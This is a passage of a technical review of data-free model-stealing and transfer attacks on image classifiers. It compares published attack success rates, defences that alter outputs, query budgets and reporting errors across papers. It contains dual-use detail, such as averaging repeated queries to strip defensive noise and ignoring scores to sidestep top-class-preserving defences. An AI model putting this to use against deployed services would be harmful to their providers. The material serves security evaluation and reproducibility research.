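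The online classifiers in the attack papers don't establish which outputs commercial services reveal either. MetaMind returned only labels in 2016. Zhang and colleagues put a tutorial's example digit classifier on Azure themselves, so their experiment shows only that an attack can work through a web service.

A service can also return more than a label but less than the full set of probabilities. According to *Caliber*, commercial language-model services expose log-probabilities for only the top few candidates. Suppose an image classifier with a hundred classes did the same and returned 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05 for its top three. The attacker would know that the other 97 classes share the remaining 0.10, but not how it is divided among them. They could spread it evenly, at about 0.001 per class, and train as if they had the full vector. This attacker knows the second most likely class, which a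 label alone would not reveal, but not the full ranking, so neither a success rate measured with labels nor one measured with full probabilities describes their position exactly.

Even a full vector may contain little usable detail. *ADS-C* measured how confident three classifiers were on real test images:

| Dataset | Median top probability | Median total for all other classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Over 0.99999 | 0.0000008 |
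| Tiny ImageNet | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

Rounding the probabilities for a typical CIFAR-10 image to five decimal places would reduce them to a label. Copies trained on the unrounded probabilities reached 81.44% accuracy, no better than the 81.55% for copies trained on labels. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.34% and 47.01%. Those copies learned from real training images, but a victim may be less certain about the synthetic images in a data-free attack.

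How a service scales its scores also affects the copy's accuracy. When the service divided its logits by 4 before the softmax, accuracy rose by 4.7 points for the CIFAR-100 copy and 1.6 points for the Tiny ImageNet copy, but fell by 1 point for the CIFAR-10 copy. "Probability-based" therefore covers services that reveal very different amounts of information. Such scaling does not change the labels.

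### Defences that alter the output

A service can also change its scores on purpose. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls this output perturbation, which it defines as modifying predictions or confidence scores before returning them. Most of these defences are designed to make the probabilities less useful for training a copy of the model without changing the top class that ordinary users see.

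The defence in *Caliber* adds Gaussian noise to the logits used to answer suspicious accounts. Suppose a two-class victim gives its top class a logit 4 higher than the other, or odds of about 55 to 1. If the noise on each logit has a standard deviation of 1, the reported odds will typically fall between 13 to 1 and 220 to 1, but the label will change only about 0.2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 4, the label would change about 24% of the time. At low noise, the defence therefore disrupts a probability-based attack much more than a label-based one.

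An attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same image repeatedly and averaging the logits. Averaging four responses halves the standard deviation of the noise but uses four queries per image, so a budget of 250,000 queries would cover only 62,500 different images. The provider can block this by tying the noise to the image, so that every repeat returns the same altered scores. The attacker would then need to average over different images to which the victim gives nearly the same logits.

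The defence in *ADS-C* never changes the top class. It uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the attacker's to estimate which changes to the probabilities would most harm a copy. It then applies the strongest change that leaves the top class slightly ahead. Suppose the top class leads a rival by 2.0 in logits and must stay ahead by at least 0.05. If each unit of strength reduces the lead by 4, the strength can be at most (2.0 − 0.05)/4 ≈ 0.49.

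At the strongest setting in the main tests, this had a large effect on copies trained on probabilities and none on the labels available to an attacker:

| Dataset | Original probabilities | Altered probabilities | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% |

These figures measure the copy's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the copy also agreed with the victim on fewer images, 52% instead of 83%. An evaluator who tested only probabilities would think the defence works very well, but an attacker could avoid it by keeping only the top class. The experiment used 50,000 real images and didn't measure attack success, so the size of the effect on a data-free attack's ASR is unknown.

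Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, tested defences against methods that query with synthetic images. They used DFME for the probability-based attack and another method, DFMS-HL, for the label-based one. The copies had these accuracies:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% | 58.72% | 72.57% |
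| Random changes to probabilities | 84.28% | 84.02% | 41.69% | 72.43% |
| Prediction poisoning | 78.06% | 84.06% | 38.72% | 71.83% |
| MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% | 15.28% | 55.82% |

The two attacks had different query budgets, and Yang and colleagues class DFMS as a method that uses real proxy images. The undefended scores therefore don't show whether labels or probabilities are better for an attacker. The changes within each column are more informative. Prediction poisoning, which alters the probabilities to mislead the copy's training, lowered the probability-based copy's score by 9.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, but lowered the label-based copy's score by less than 1 point on either. This fits Mei and colleagues' view that defences which preserve the top class offer almost no protection against label-based theft.

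Some defences, however, also work against label-based copying. MISLEADER replaces the original classifier with a group of models trained to stay accurate while being hard to copy, so it can change the decision boundaries as well as the scores. It lowered the accuracy of the label-based copy by 13.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.8 on CIFAR-100. The defended service was slightly more accurate than the original classifier on both datasets.

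Mei and colleagues take a more direct approach and return a random class to accounts that look malicious. Their detector uses the victim model's internal features to compare an account's recent queries with the victim's training data. Synthetic images may be easy to spot this way because they often look unlike real data. But a legitimate user with unusual images could also receive random classes.

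Changing labels for everyone more clearly harms the service itself. One variant of the defence in *ADS-C* applied the full change to a random tenth of images, even if it altered the top class. The label-based copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.55% to 73.1%, but the service's own accuracy fell by 7.9 points. A provider therefore has more freedom to alter probabilities than labels, which makes label-based attacks a useful test of any defence claimed to stop copying.

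### What each setting can answer

A label-based success rate estimates the threat to a service that returns only its top class. It also applies to services that return unaltered labels with rounded or altered scores, because an attacker can ignore the scores. For the same reason, if a method works with either labels or probabilities, its label-based rate is a useful minimum for the threat from an attacker who sees probabilities.

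A probability-based success rate shows what a method can do with the victim's full, unaltered output. It is the appropriate test for gradient estimation and for losses that depend on the relationships between scores. It can also show how much a provider would gain by hiding the scores, but only when compared with the label-based success rate for the same method and victim. The provider has a reason to hide the scores if doing so lowers the success rate from 60% to 30%, but if the rate only falls from 99% to 98%, hiding them would inconvenience users for little benefit.

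The ranking of methods can change with the output type, so a paper that tests only one setting supports claims only about that setting. For example, DST's lead on CIFAR-10 with probabilities doesn't show that it would also lead on CIFAR-10 with labels.

The work needed to report both label and probability results depends on where the queries come from. If an attack uses a fixed set of images, such as pictures from a diffusion model, one set of probability responses is enough for both tests, because each label is the class with the highest probability. The researcher trains two substitutes but queries the victim only once per image. If a generator adapts to the victim's responses, different responses lead to different images, so each setting requires its own queries and a full training run. A researcher who can't do this for every experiment could run the leading methods in both settings on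 one dataset, and leave the label result blank for any method that can't use labels.

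## Why success rates from different papers rarely compare

Three papers report how often DaST fools a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 when the attacker sees probabilities and uses untargeted PGD. The scores range from 10% to 56%:

| Paper | Substitute | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2020) | ResNet-18 | 10.04% |
| Zhou and colleagues (2020) | ResNet-50 | 29.10% |
| Zhou and colleagues (2020) | VGG-13 | 56.14% |
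| Wang and colleagues (2021) | VGG-13 | 32.45% |
| Wang and colleagues (2022) | ResNet-34 | 56.25% |

As far as Zhou and colleagues report, the first three scores differ only in the substitute's architecture, so that choice can change the success rate by 46 percentage points. Architecture can't explain why the two VGG-13 scores are almost 24 points apart. The 2020 and 2022 papers used different substitutes, so their similar scores of about 56% don't confirm each other.

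Papers disagree just as much about the method of Zhang and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues call DFTA and Shi and colleagues call TEBA. All three papers tested it on CIFAR-10 with labels and untargeted PGD:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.41% | 52.90% | 49.44% |
| Training queries | 250,000 | 8 million | 150,000 |
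| Victim | ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | Not stated |
| Substitute | ResNet-18 | VGG-13 and Inception-v3 together | Not stated |
| ε | 8/255 | Not stated | 8/255 |
| Step size | 2/255 | Not stated | 2/255 |
| Number of steps | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The query budget is unlikely to be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues report a 98.0% success rate with BIM after only 60,000 queries, and both later papers allowed more. The cause could be the substitute, the victim's weights, the attack settings or a mistake in one of the implementations. No paper changed these one at a time, so the published results don't show which is responsible.

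### Query budgets

A score at one query budget is a poor guide to the score at another. Three papers give success rates for DFME, which estimates the victim's gradients, with untargeted BIM on CIFAR-10:

| Training queries | Attack success rate | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 20.17% | Shi and colleagues |
| 250,000 | 43.33% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 4 million | 97.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
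| 8 million | 97.80% | Yang and colleagues |

DFME had access to probabilities in the first, second and fourth tests, and Zhang and colleagues don't state the output type for the third. The second and third tests come from the same paper, so they are the best evidence that the query budget matters. At 250,000 queries, DFME was more than 55 percentage points behind Zhang and colleagues' own method, but at 4 million it had caught up. These results are evidence that their method needs far fewer queries, but not that it reaches a higher final success rate.

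Success rates are also hard to compare unless papers count queries in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' method sends the victim each synthetic image and an adversarial version of it, and MAZE spends most of its queries on estimating gradients. Counting only training images would understate the number of queries both methods use.

Methods with equal query budgets can still have unequal resources. Shi and colleagues gave every method 150,000 queries in their attack tests, but their own substitute model had already trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model. They generated 200,000 of these images per dataset without querying the victim. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can use a diffusion model and is limited only by queries, but it is less informative about which method makes better use of each response.

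The query budget can also change how a method trains. Yang and colleagues multiply the substitute's learning rate by 0.3 after 40% of the budget and again after 80%. A run planned for 3 million queries has therefore had both reductions by 2.4 million, while a run planned for 8 million has its first at 3.2 million. The longer run's success rate at 3 million queries would probably underestimate what the method could do with a budget of 3 million.

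### The victim and the substitute

Wang and colleagues (2021) tested how the choice of substitute affects their own method, DDG+AST. Against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the untargeted success rate with probability outputs ranged from 39.78% with an AlexNet substitute to 49.28% with a ResNet-18. DDG+AST's score against this victim was 11.6 points higher in the 2022 paper, which used a ResNet-34 substitute, than in the 2021 paper, where the default was a VGG-13. The 2021 score with a ResNet-34 was 48.94%, so using the same substitute still leaves a gap of 5 points that must have another cause.

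The substitute can also change the order of the methods. In the DST paper, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave three rival methods a choice of five substitutes. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the untargeted success rates with probabilities were:

| Substitute | DaST | MAZE | DDG+AST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 23.48% | 36.88% | 36.02% |
| VGG-19 | 45.83% | 29.42% | 52.30% |
| ResNet-18 | 34.87% | 38.47% | 47.21% |
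| ResNet-34 | 49.36% | 52.99% | 50.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.20% | 50.35% | 49.46% |

MAZE ranks last of the three with a VGG-19 substitute and first with a ResNet-34. Because a single shared architecture may suit one method better than another, it is useful to also compare methods using the best substitute for each. DST scored 54.93%, beating every rival even when each used its best substitute, but its lead over DDG+AST fell from 4.63 points with the shared ResNet-34 to 2.63 with DDG+AST's best substitute.

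Changing the victim can have as large an effect. Yang and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers, including a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their own method's untargeted success rate was 99.89% against a VGG-19, 99.78% against a ResNet-34 and 82.60% against the ViT. The ranking of two other methods also depended on the victim. DFMS, which uses real images from another source, did better than DisGUIDE against the VGG-19 (99.38% versus 95.50%) but much worse against the ResNet-34 (78.12% versus 99.60%).

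Two victim models with the same architecture can have different weights, and so different decision boundaries. Even the digit classifier on Microsoft Azure may not have been the same model in every paper. Its accuracy was 91.93% in the paper by Zhou and colleagues and 91.80% in the one by Zhang and colleagues, a difference of 13 images in the 10,000-image test set. Each team set up its own copy of the tutorial model, and the copies may have been trained separately.

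### The white-box attack and its steps

Changing the attack that generates adversarial examples from the trained substitute can reverse the ranking of substitutes. With DaST on CIFAR-10, FGSM succeeded 6.87% of the time with the VGG-13 substitute and 39.63% with the ResNet-50, while BIM succeeded 93.13% of the time with the VGG-13 and 59.71% with the ResNet-50. Zhou and colleagues used the ResNet-50 in their main CIFAR-10 table, so that table doesn't include DaST's best BIM result.

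An attack's name doesn't fully specify its settings. BIM and PGD differ mainly in PGD's random starting point, so with matching settings they should usually give similar results. In Zhang and colleagues' label-based tests on CIFAR-10, their untargeted scores were 99.22% and 99.41%. But in Zhou and colleagues' probability-based tests on MNIST, BIM scored 96.36% and PGD only 53.99%. BIM's average perturbation was also larger, at 4.81 compared with 3.99, so the two attacks probably had different step sizes or numbers of steps. If so, Zhou and colleagues used a weaker version of PGD than Zhang and colleagues did.

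A larger benchmark isolates the effect of this choice. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than 100 transfer attacks and compared them under common settings. They built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with ε = 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. Some of the results against three victims were:

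| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| BIM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| BIM with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| RAP | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23.8% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

RAP looks for adversarial examples that still work after a further perturbation chosen to undo them. It more than doubled BIM's success rate against the VGG-16, with the same source model and ε. GRA was slightly less successful than RAP against the VGG-16 but almost twice as successful against the ViT. A data-free method tested with RAP or GRA could therefore score much higher than one tested with BIM, even if its substitute model were no better.

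FGSM also beat BIM against all seven undefended victims other than the ResNet-50 itself, whereas BIM usually beats FGSM in papers on data-free attacks. This is probably because BIM's repeated steps fit the perturbation closely to the source model. A close fit helps if the source model was trained to imitate the victim and hurts if the two were trained independently. Rankings from general transfer benchmarks may therefore not apply to data-free substitutes.

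### The perturbation bound

Zhou and colleagues don't state ε, but the average distances they report set a lower limit on it. If FGSM changes each of an image's n pixel values by ε, the L2 distance is ε√n. It is smaller if some of the changes would take a pixel outside its valid range. Therefore

ε ≥ distance / √n

For untargeted FGSM with probabilities, the average distance was 5.41 on MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels. If the images kept their original size and the usual scale from 0 to 1, ε was at least 5.41/√784 = 0.193, or about 49/255. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, the average distance was 1.54, so under the same assumptions ε was at least 7.1/255, which is consistent with the common choice of 8/255.

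Zhang and colleagues used a smaller bound for digits, ε = 32/255, which they give for "FMNIST and FMNIST", presumably meaning MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. At that bound, the L2 distance on a digit can't exceed 28 × 32/255 = 3.51. Zhou and colleagues' average distances for FGSM, BIM and PGD on MNIST and Azure are all larger. When Zhang and colleagues retested DaST on Azure with probabilities and untargeted BIM, its success rate was 78.91%, compared with 96.42% in the original paper. They had cut training queries to 10,000. If they kept ε at 32/255, the perturbations were also smaller, so the drop can't be attributed to the query budget alone.

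An ε without a norm or pixel scale is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues (2021) set "ε = 8" for all their tests. If this means 8/255 under the L∞ norm, the L2 distance on a 28 × 28 digit can be at most 0.88. Yet in their untargeted tests on MNIST, DaST's success rate was between 54.82% and 59.62%, slightly above the 53.99% that Zhou and colleagues got with an average distance of 3.99. Either the 2021 victim models were much easier to fool or the 8 means something different for digits.

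The usual value of ε has also fallen. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a shift from 16/255 in earlier work on transfer attacks to 8/255 and even 4/255, because strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at 16/255. *RobustBlack* (2024) used 4/255 to test ten transfer attacks against defended classifiers, while the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues kept 16/255. A newer attack can therefore have a lower success rate than an older one only because it was tested at a smaller ε.

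### When training stops

In DaST's pseudocode, training appears to stop once the substitute's accuracy and attack success rate no longer improve. Zhou and colleagues don't specify which images they used to measure this improvement. If they used the same test images as for their published scores, those scores are likely to be too high.

Part of the bias comes from sampling error. Suppose the true success rate is 50% at each of 20 checkpoints (saved versions of the substitute), and a researcher tests each one on 1,000 images. The standard error is 1.6 points, so the highest of the 20 scores would average about 53% if the errors were independent. In practice, the bias would be smaller because checkpoints tested on the same images tend to have similar sampling errors.

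Real differences between checkpoints can cause a larger distortion. Suppose the true success rate swings between 30% and 60% during training, which is plausible given how sharply DaST's success rate fluctuated when Zhang and colleagues retrained it. A researcher who picks the best checkpoint would report about 60%, which may be accurate for that checkpoint, but an attacker who stopped at an arbitrary point would average about 45%.

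An attacker could find a good checkpoint by testing adversarial examples on the victim, but those queries should count towards the budget. Testing 1,000 images at 20 checkpoints takes 20,000 queries. That is negligible next to the 20 million queries DaST used on Azure, but it is twice the budget in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Azure.

Other papers set the end of training in advance. Wang and colleagues stop at the 150th epoch for both DDG+AST and DST, and Yang and colleagues train until the query budget runs out. A fixed endpoint avoids choosing a checkpoint by its test score, but an unstable method can happen to perform poorly at that point. Averaging over several training runs reduces that risk.

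### Unequal baselines

A baseline is an existing method that a paper runs for comparison, and its score depends on how well the researchers adapt and tune it. In the DST paper's main untargeted comparison, DST beat DDG+AST against all nine victims. But DST's scores were lower than the originally published DDG+AST scores for five of those nine combinations of dataset and architecture. With an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, for example, DST's winning score was 47.20%, while the 2021 paper reported 55.76% for DDG+AST. This doesn't prove that DDG+AST is better, because the two papers used different substitutes and may have used different victim weights. But the claim that DST is an improvement depends on the new runs of DDG+AST.

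Adapting a baseline to a different type of output adds another uncertainty. After Zhang and colleagues adapted DFME to labels, its untargeted PGD score on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries was 40.51%, almost the same as its 40.69% with probabilities. On MNIST with 10 million queries, it scored 56.46% with labels and 75.88% with probabilities. The information lost by using labels and the adaptation itself could each have contributed to that gap.

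Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting DFME keep its probabilities, but their main table then combines attackers with different kinds of access:

| Method | Victim's output | Real proxy images | Untargeted PGD, CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Probabilities | No | 97.14% |
| DFMS | Labels | Yes | 78.12% |
| STDatav2 | Labels | Yes | 99.14% |
| DFTA | Labels | No | 52.90% |
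| DisGUIDE | Labels | No | 99.60% |
| KOEnsAttack | Labels | No | 99.78% |

Proxy images are real images from a source other than the victim's training set. Access to them should help the methods compared with KOEnsAttack, and on CIFAR-10 those methods also had 8 million queries, while KOEnsAttack had 3 million. These disadvantages make KOEnsAttack's lead more impressive, although its 0.18-point margin over DisGUIDE is too small to mean much.

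In this table, DFME had access to probabilities and millions of queries, and it finished 44 points ahead of DFTA. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it had labels and 250,000 queries, and it finished 59 points behind DFTA. Neither comparison can establish which training method is better in general.

Yang and colleagues also used the same two substitutes, VGG-13 and Inception-v3, for every method. This removes one difference between the methods, but KOEnsAttack and DisGUIDE were designed for two substitutes and DFTA for one. Using two might help DFTA, because adversarial examples that fool two models often transfer better, or it might disrupt training tuned for a single model. Testing DFTA with its original ResNet-18 would have helped show which effect occurred.

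Some baseline scores may come from failed training runs. On Tiny ImageNet, DFTA's untargeted success rate was 0% with FGSM, 0% with BIM and 8.479% with PGD. A collapsed substitute with zero gradients would produce this pattern. FGSM and BIM would return each image unchanged, and they would never succeed because the success rate only counts images the victim already classified correctly. PGD starts from a random point within the perturbation bound, so it would still add noise, which might fool the victim about 8% of the time. Yang and colleagues don't discuss these scores, but if this explanation is right, the scores don't show how well a working DFTA substitute transfers.

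### Copied scores and reporting errors

Researchers sometimes copy a score from another paper to avoid running the method again. The copied score was measured with that paper's victim model, ε and query budget, and any mistake in the original table carries over.

Wang and colleagues (2022) give two sets of results for the Azure classifier. One table labels the attack as PGD and the other as BIM, but the probability-based scores are the same to two decimal places for all four data-free substitute methods:

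| Method | Azure, labelled PGD | Azure, labelled BIM | MNIST AlexNet, PGD | MNIST AlexNet, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 92.48% | 92.48% | 63.34% | 81.52% |
| MAZE | 93.95% | 93.95% | 65.82% | 74.83% |
| DDG+AST | 93.29% | 93.29% | 68.29% | 76.70% |
| DST | 95.02% | 95.02% | 70.48% | 82.45% |

On the MNIST AlexNet, the two attacks differed by 8 to 18 points, so four exact matches on Azure are very unlikely to be a coincidence. One of the labels is probably wrong. The attack in the BIM table may really have been PGD, since DaST's average distance there is 3.79, closer to the 3.88 that Zhou and colleagues reported for PGD on Azure than to their 4.79 for BIM. This is weak evidence, because the two papers may have used different settings.

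Zhou and colleagues' paper has similar slips. Its comparison with query-based attacks on Azure gives probability-based DaST a BIM score of 96.83%, but the detailed results list 96.83% for FGSM and 96.42% for BIM. On MNIST, the large substitute's untargeted C&W score is 27.35% in one table and 23.80% in another. The second figure and its average distance match the targeted result.

Some errors affect the query budget or the output type. Zhang and colleagues report the same MNIST scores for their method at 10,000 and 20,000 queries, except for one value that differs by 0.01 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the label-based scores in one table appear as probability-based scores in the other, and vice versa, so one table probably has its rows swapped. They also write that DFME needed 400 million queries to match their method on CIFAR-10, but their graph stops at 4 million. The graph is probably right,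 because they elsewhere give the saving as 3.75%, and 150,000 is 3.75% of 4 million.

The paper's headline result for Azure is a 100% success rate with 0.46% of DaST's query budget, but that percentage is correct only for probability outputs. The paper's method used 9,200 queries, which is 0.46% of the 2 million at which DaST's success rate levelled off with probabilities. With labels, DaST needed 20 million, so the figure should be 0.046%. The paper cites both budgets but applies 0.46% to both output types, which understates the reduction in queries for labels.

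Shi and colleagues give three figures for their improvement on CIFAR-100: 58.2% in the introduction, 15.36% in the main results and 41.74% in the appendix. The 41.74% figure is the lead over the best baseline with probabilities. The 15.36% figure matches the label-based lead on CIFAR-10 (70.79% minus 55.43%), so it probably belongs to the wrong dataset. It is safer to recalculate an improvement from the tables, and check that the tables agree, before citing it.

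### Critiques and stricter tests

Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues argue that comparing success rates directly across papers is a fallacy, because papers define success differently. They propose checking whether the victim must give a wrong answer, whether the attack must stay within a query limit, and whether the perturbation must stay within ε. For example, they compare a 92.2% success rate for the Square attack with 100% for ZO-ADMM, but only the Square attack had to stay within a perturbation bound. Their results table lists ZO-ADMM at 98% rather than 100%.

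Their check can rule out a bad comparison, but passing it doesn't make a comparison fair. They classify DaST with the Adaptive attack, which can use from 1% to 100% of the victim's training data. Their query condition also covers only the queries used to make each adversarial example, so a data-free attack could use 10,000 or 20 million training queries without changing its classification. They acknowledge that transfer attacks make slightly different assumptions and are hard to compare directly.

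When Wang and colleagues tested transfer attacks under shared settings in their 2026 benchmark, some failed to beat established baselines. The older BIM with momentum averaged 38.3% across 13 undefended and defended targets, while three later methods, I-FGS²M, AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM, averaged between 31.4% and 36.3%. They conclude that some earlier studies may not have made fair comparisons. But their benchmark fixes the source model, so it tests only the final stage of a data-free attack. A benchmark for the whole process would also need to control how researchers train the substitute model.

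Results from a shared setup can still be misleading if the setup restricts the attacker too much. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks understate transfer attacks because they build adversarial examples only on undefended models. The paper compares an attacker restricted to undefended models with one who can also choose a defended model. On CIFAR-10, having that choice increased the expected loss in the victim's accuracy by 12.58 points, a factor of 3.73, which implies a rise from about 4.6 points to 17.2. On ImageNet, the loss increased by 4.22 points, a factor of 2.15.

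*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) addresses the opposite error, overstating transfer. A large ε can damage an image so much that the victim fails for reasons unrelated to the source model, so the paper's main test is untargeted with ε = 4/255. Most attacks have a targeted success rate of nearly 0% at that ε, so an additional targeted test uses 16/255. The paper also tests transfer between robust and non-robust models with the same architecture, to separate the effect of shared architecture from that of similar defensive training. All tests use only images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly, so a difference between victims can't come from different sets of eligible images.

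### Settings to fix or report

Which settings a comparison should fix depends on its purpose. To find out which training method produces the best substitute, researchers should keep the victim, the queries and the white-box attack the same. To find out which complete attack is most dangerous, they can let each method use its best substitute and white-box attack, as long as every method gets a similar amount of tuning. In either case, readers need the following details:

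| Setting | Details needed |
|---|---|
| Victim | Architecture, clean accuracy and, if possible, the weights |
| Victim's output | Labels or probabilities, including any rounding |
| Query budget | All queries used for training, gradient estimation and choosing a checkpoint |
| Other resources | Proxy images, pre-trained models and diffusion models |
| Substitute | Architecture, number of models and training loss |
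| White-box attack | Loss, step size, number of steps, random starts and software version |
| Perturbation | Norm, ε, pixel scale and image size |
| Test images | Eligibility rule, number of images and how targets were chosen |
| End of training | Stopping rule and the images used to apply it |
| Baselines | Any adaptation, how much tuning each received, and which scores are copied |
| Repeats | Number of full training runs and the spread of their scores |

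Publishing the weights of both the victim and the substitute would solve many of these problems. Other researchers could then run the same white-box attack at the same ε on substitutes from different papers, without repeating millions of training queries. They would still need to check that the substitutes had imitated the same victim under similar query budgets.

Without the weights, the safest evidence is a comparison within one paper that changes a single setting. For a method tested in several papers, a researcher could first try to reproduce its original score with the original settings, then change them one at a time to match the later test. For Zhang and colleagues' method, the first run would use the ResNet-18 substitute and 250,000 queries that gave 99.41%. If that run failed to reach 99%, the problem would lie in the implementation or in a setting that the original paper left out.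 Otherwise, the next run would change only the substitute, replacing it with Yang and colleagues' pair. If the success rate then fell to near 53%, the substitutes would be the likely cause.

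## What a high success rate shows about the substitute

Adversarial images made with a substitute can often fool the victim model even when the substitute is a poor copy of it. The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how the victim responds to images altered using the substitute's gradients, while accuracy and agreement depend on the labels the models give to unaltered images. The three measures often improve together, but some of the field's best-known results come from substitutes that classify images badly.

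### How the measures can diverge

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of research on model stealing, define accuracy and fidelity, another name for agreement. For N test images, with S as the substitute and V as the victim:

Accuracy = #{S(xᵢ) = yᵢ} / N

Agreement = #{S(xᵢ) = V(xᵢ)} / N

If a victim is 90% accurate, a perfect copy of it has 90% accuracy and 100% agreement, because it repeats the victim's mistakes. Accuracy and agreement can differ only on images that the victim gets wrong, so the gap between them is never larger than the victim's error rate, whereas no such limit links ASR to either measure.

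For example, suppose each image consists of two numbers. Images of class A are all (−1, −1), images of class B are all (1, 1), and there are equally many of each. The victim looks only at the first number and answers B if it is positive. The attacker uses untargeted FGSM with ε = 1.5 on one of two substitutes:

| Substitute | Accuracy | Agreement | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers B if the first number is above 5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
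| Answers B if the second number is positive | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first substitute labels every image A, so it is no better than guessing. But its gradients are correct in one respect, since raising the first number makes B more likely. FGSM therefore moves the A images from −1 to 0.5 and the B images from 1 to −0.5, and the victim misclassifies all of them. The second substitute labels every image correctly, but FGSM changes only the second number, which doesn't affect the victim's output. The test images can't reveal this flaw because their two numbers always match, but an image such as (1, −1) would.

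### Poor classifiers that attack well

The substitute that Zhou and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with probabilities was only 25.15% accurate, when guessing would give 10%. They compared it with a ResNet-50 trained on the victim's training set. They don't give the ResNet-50's accuracy, but such networks usually exceed 90% on CIFAR-10. The distances below are average L2 perturbations:

| Attack | DaST's ASR | ResNet-50's ASR | DaST's distance | ResNet-50's distance |
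|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | 39.63% | 39.10% | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Untargeted BIM | 59.71% | 59.18% | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Untargeted PGD | 29.10% | 35.40% | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Untargeted C&W | 13.52% | 9.76% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Targeted FGSM | 6.69% | 9.62% | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Targeted BIM | 20.22% | 17.43% | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Targeted PGD | 14.09% | 10.46% | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Targeted C&W | 26.53% | 23.15% | 1.98 | 2.05 |

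DaST's substitute scored higher in six of the eight tests. In three of those six, its perturbations were also 7% to 18% larger, which may explain its higher scores. The two C&W results are stronger evidence for DaST, because its perturbations there were slightly smaller. The safer conclusion is that the two substitutes were about equally good for attacking this victim.

Zhou and colleagues don't report agreement, but the accuracy limits what it could have been. If the victim was 90% accurate, agreement was at most about 35%, so the substitute gave a different label from the victim on at least about two-thirds of the test images. It still matched the ResNet-50 as a source of adversarial examples.

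Wang and colleagues (2021) tested what seems the most direct way to copy a classifier, which is to query it with its own training images. They also tried queries from ImageNet. Some of the untargeted PGD results were:

| Victim and output type | Victim's training images | ImageNet | DDG+AST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST AlexNet, probabilities | 41.36% | 44.78% | 66.31% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-16, probabilities | 23.15% | 22.94% | 42.31% |
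| CIFAR-100 VGG-19, probabilities | 14.47% | 17.26% | 35.48% |
| MNIST AlexNet, labels | 17.45% | 18.26% | 31.74% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-16, labels | 10.43% | 12.73% | 26.92% |
| CIFAR-100 VGG-19, labels | 5.01% | 8.38% | 23.48% |

In all 36 combinations of victim, goal and output type, substitutes trained on the victim's training images had a lower ASR than those from both DDG+AST and DaST, which used only synthetic images. ImageNet also gave a higher ASR than the training images in 30 of the 36, even against most of the digit classifiers, which have no correct label for photographs of animals and furniture.

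Wang and colleagues suggest that real images may make the substitute more accurate but its attacks less successful, because the images are too few and too alike. The ImageNet results fit this explanation. But the paper doesn't report the substitutes' accuracy, so readers can't check whether real images improved it or rule out a badly trained baseline. DDG+AST also generated far more images than the MNIST training set contains, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of image from the effect of the number.

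Another likely reason is that a victim labels nearly all of its training images correctly, so a substitute trained on those labels learns little that it couldn't have learned from the ordinary labels in the dataset. Its attacks then succeed only as often as attacks between independently trained classifiers. The victim's labels for synthetic images that lie between classes show where its own boundaries are.

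Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of two substitutes. On CIFAR-10, their own substitute and DFME's had almost the same untargeted BIM success rate (98.0% and 97.8%), but theirs was 61.9% accurate and DFME's only 43.9%. If the victim was 94% accurate, their substitute agreed with it on at least 56% of test images and DFME's on at most 50%. Theirs was therefore clearly the better copy, but the success rates differ by only 0.2 points, which is two images if they tested 1,024. Both rates were so close to 100% that a better copy could hardly have scored higher.

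### Accuracy and attack success during training

In other results, accuracy and ASR rise together. Zhang and colleagues plotted both during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and described them as highly correlated but gave no coefficient. ASR tended to be higher than accuracy. Shi and colleagues also reported a positive correlation. When they raised the query budget on CIFAR-10 from 10,000 to 200,000, the substitute's accuracy and its untargeted BIM success rate both rose.

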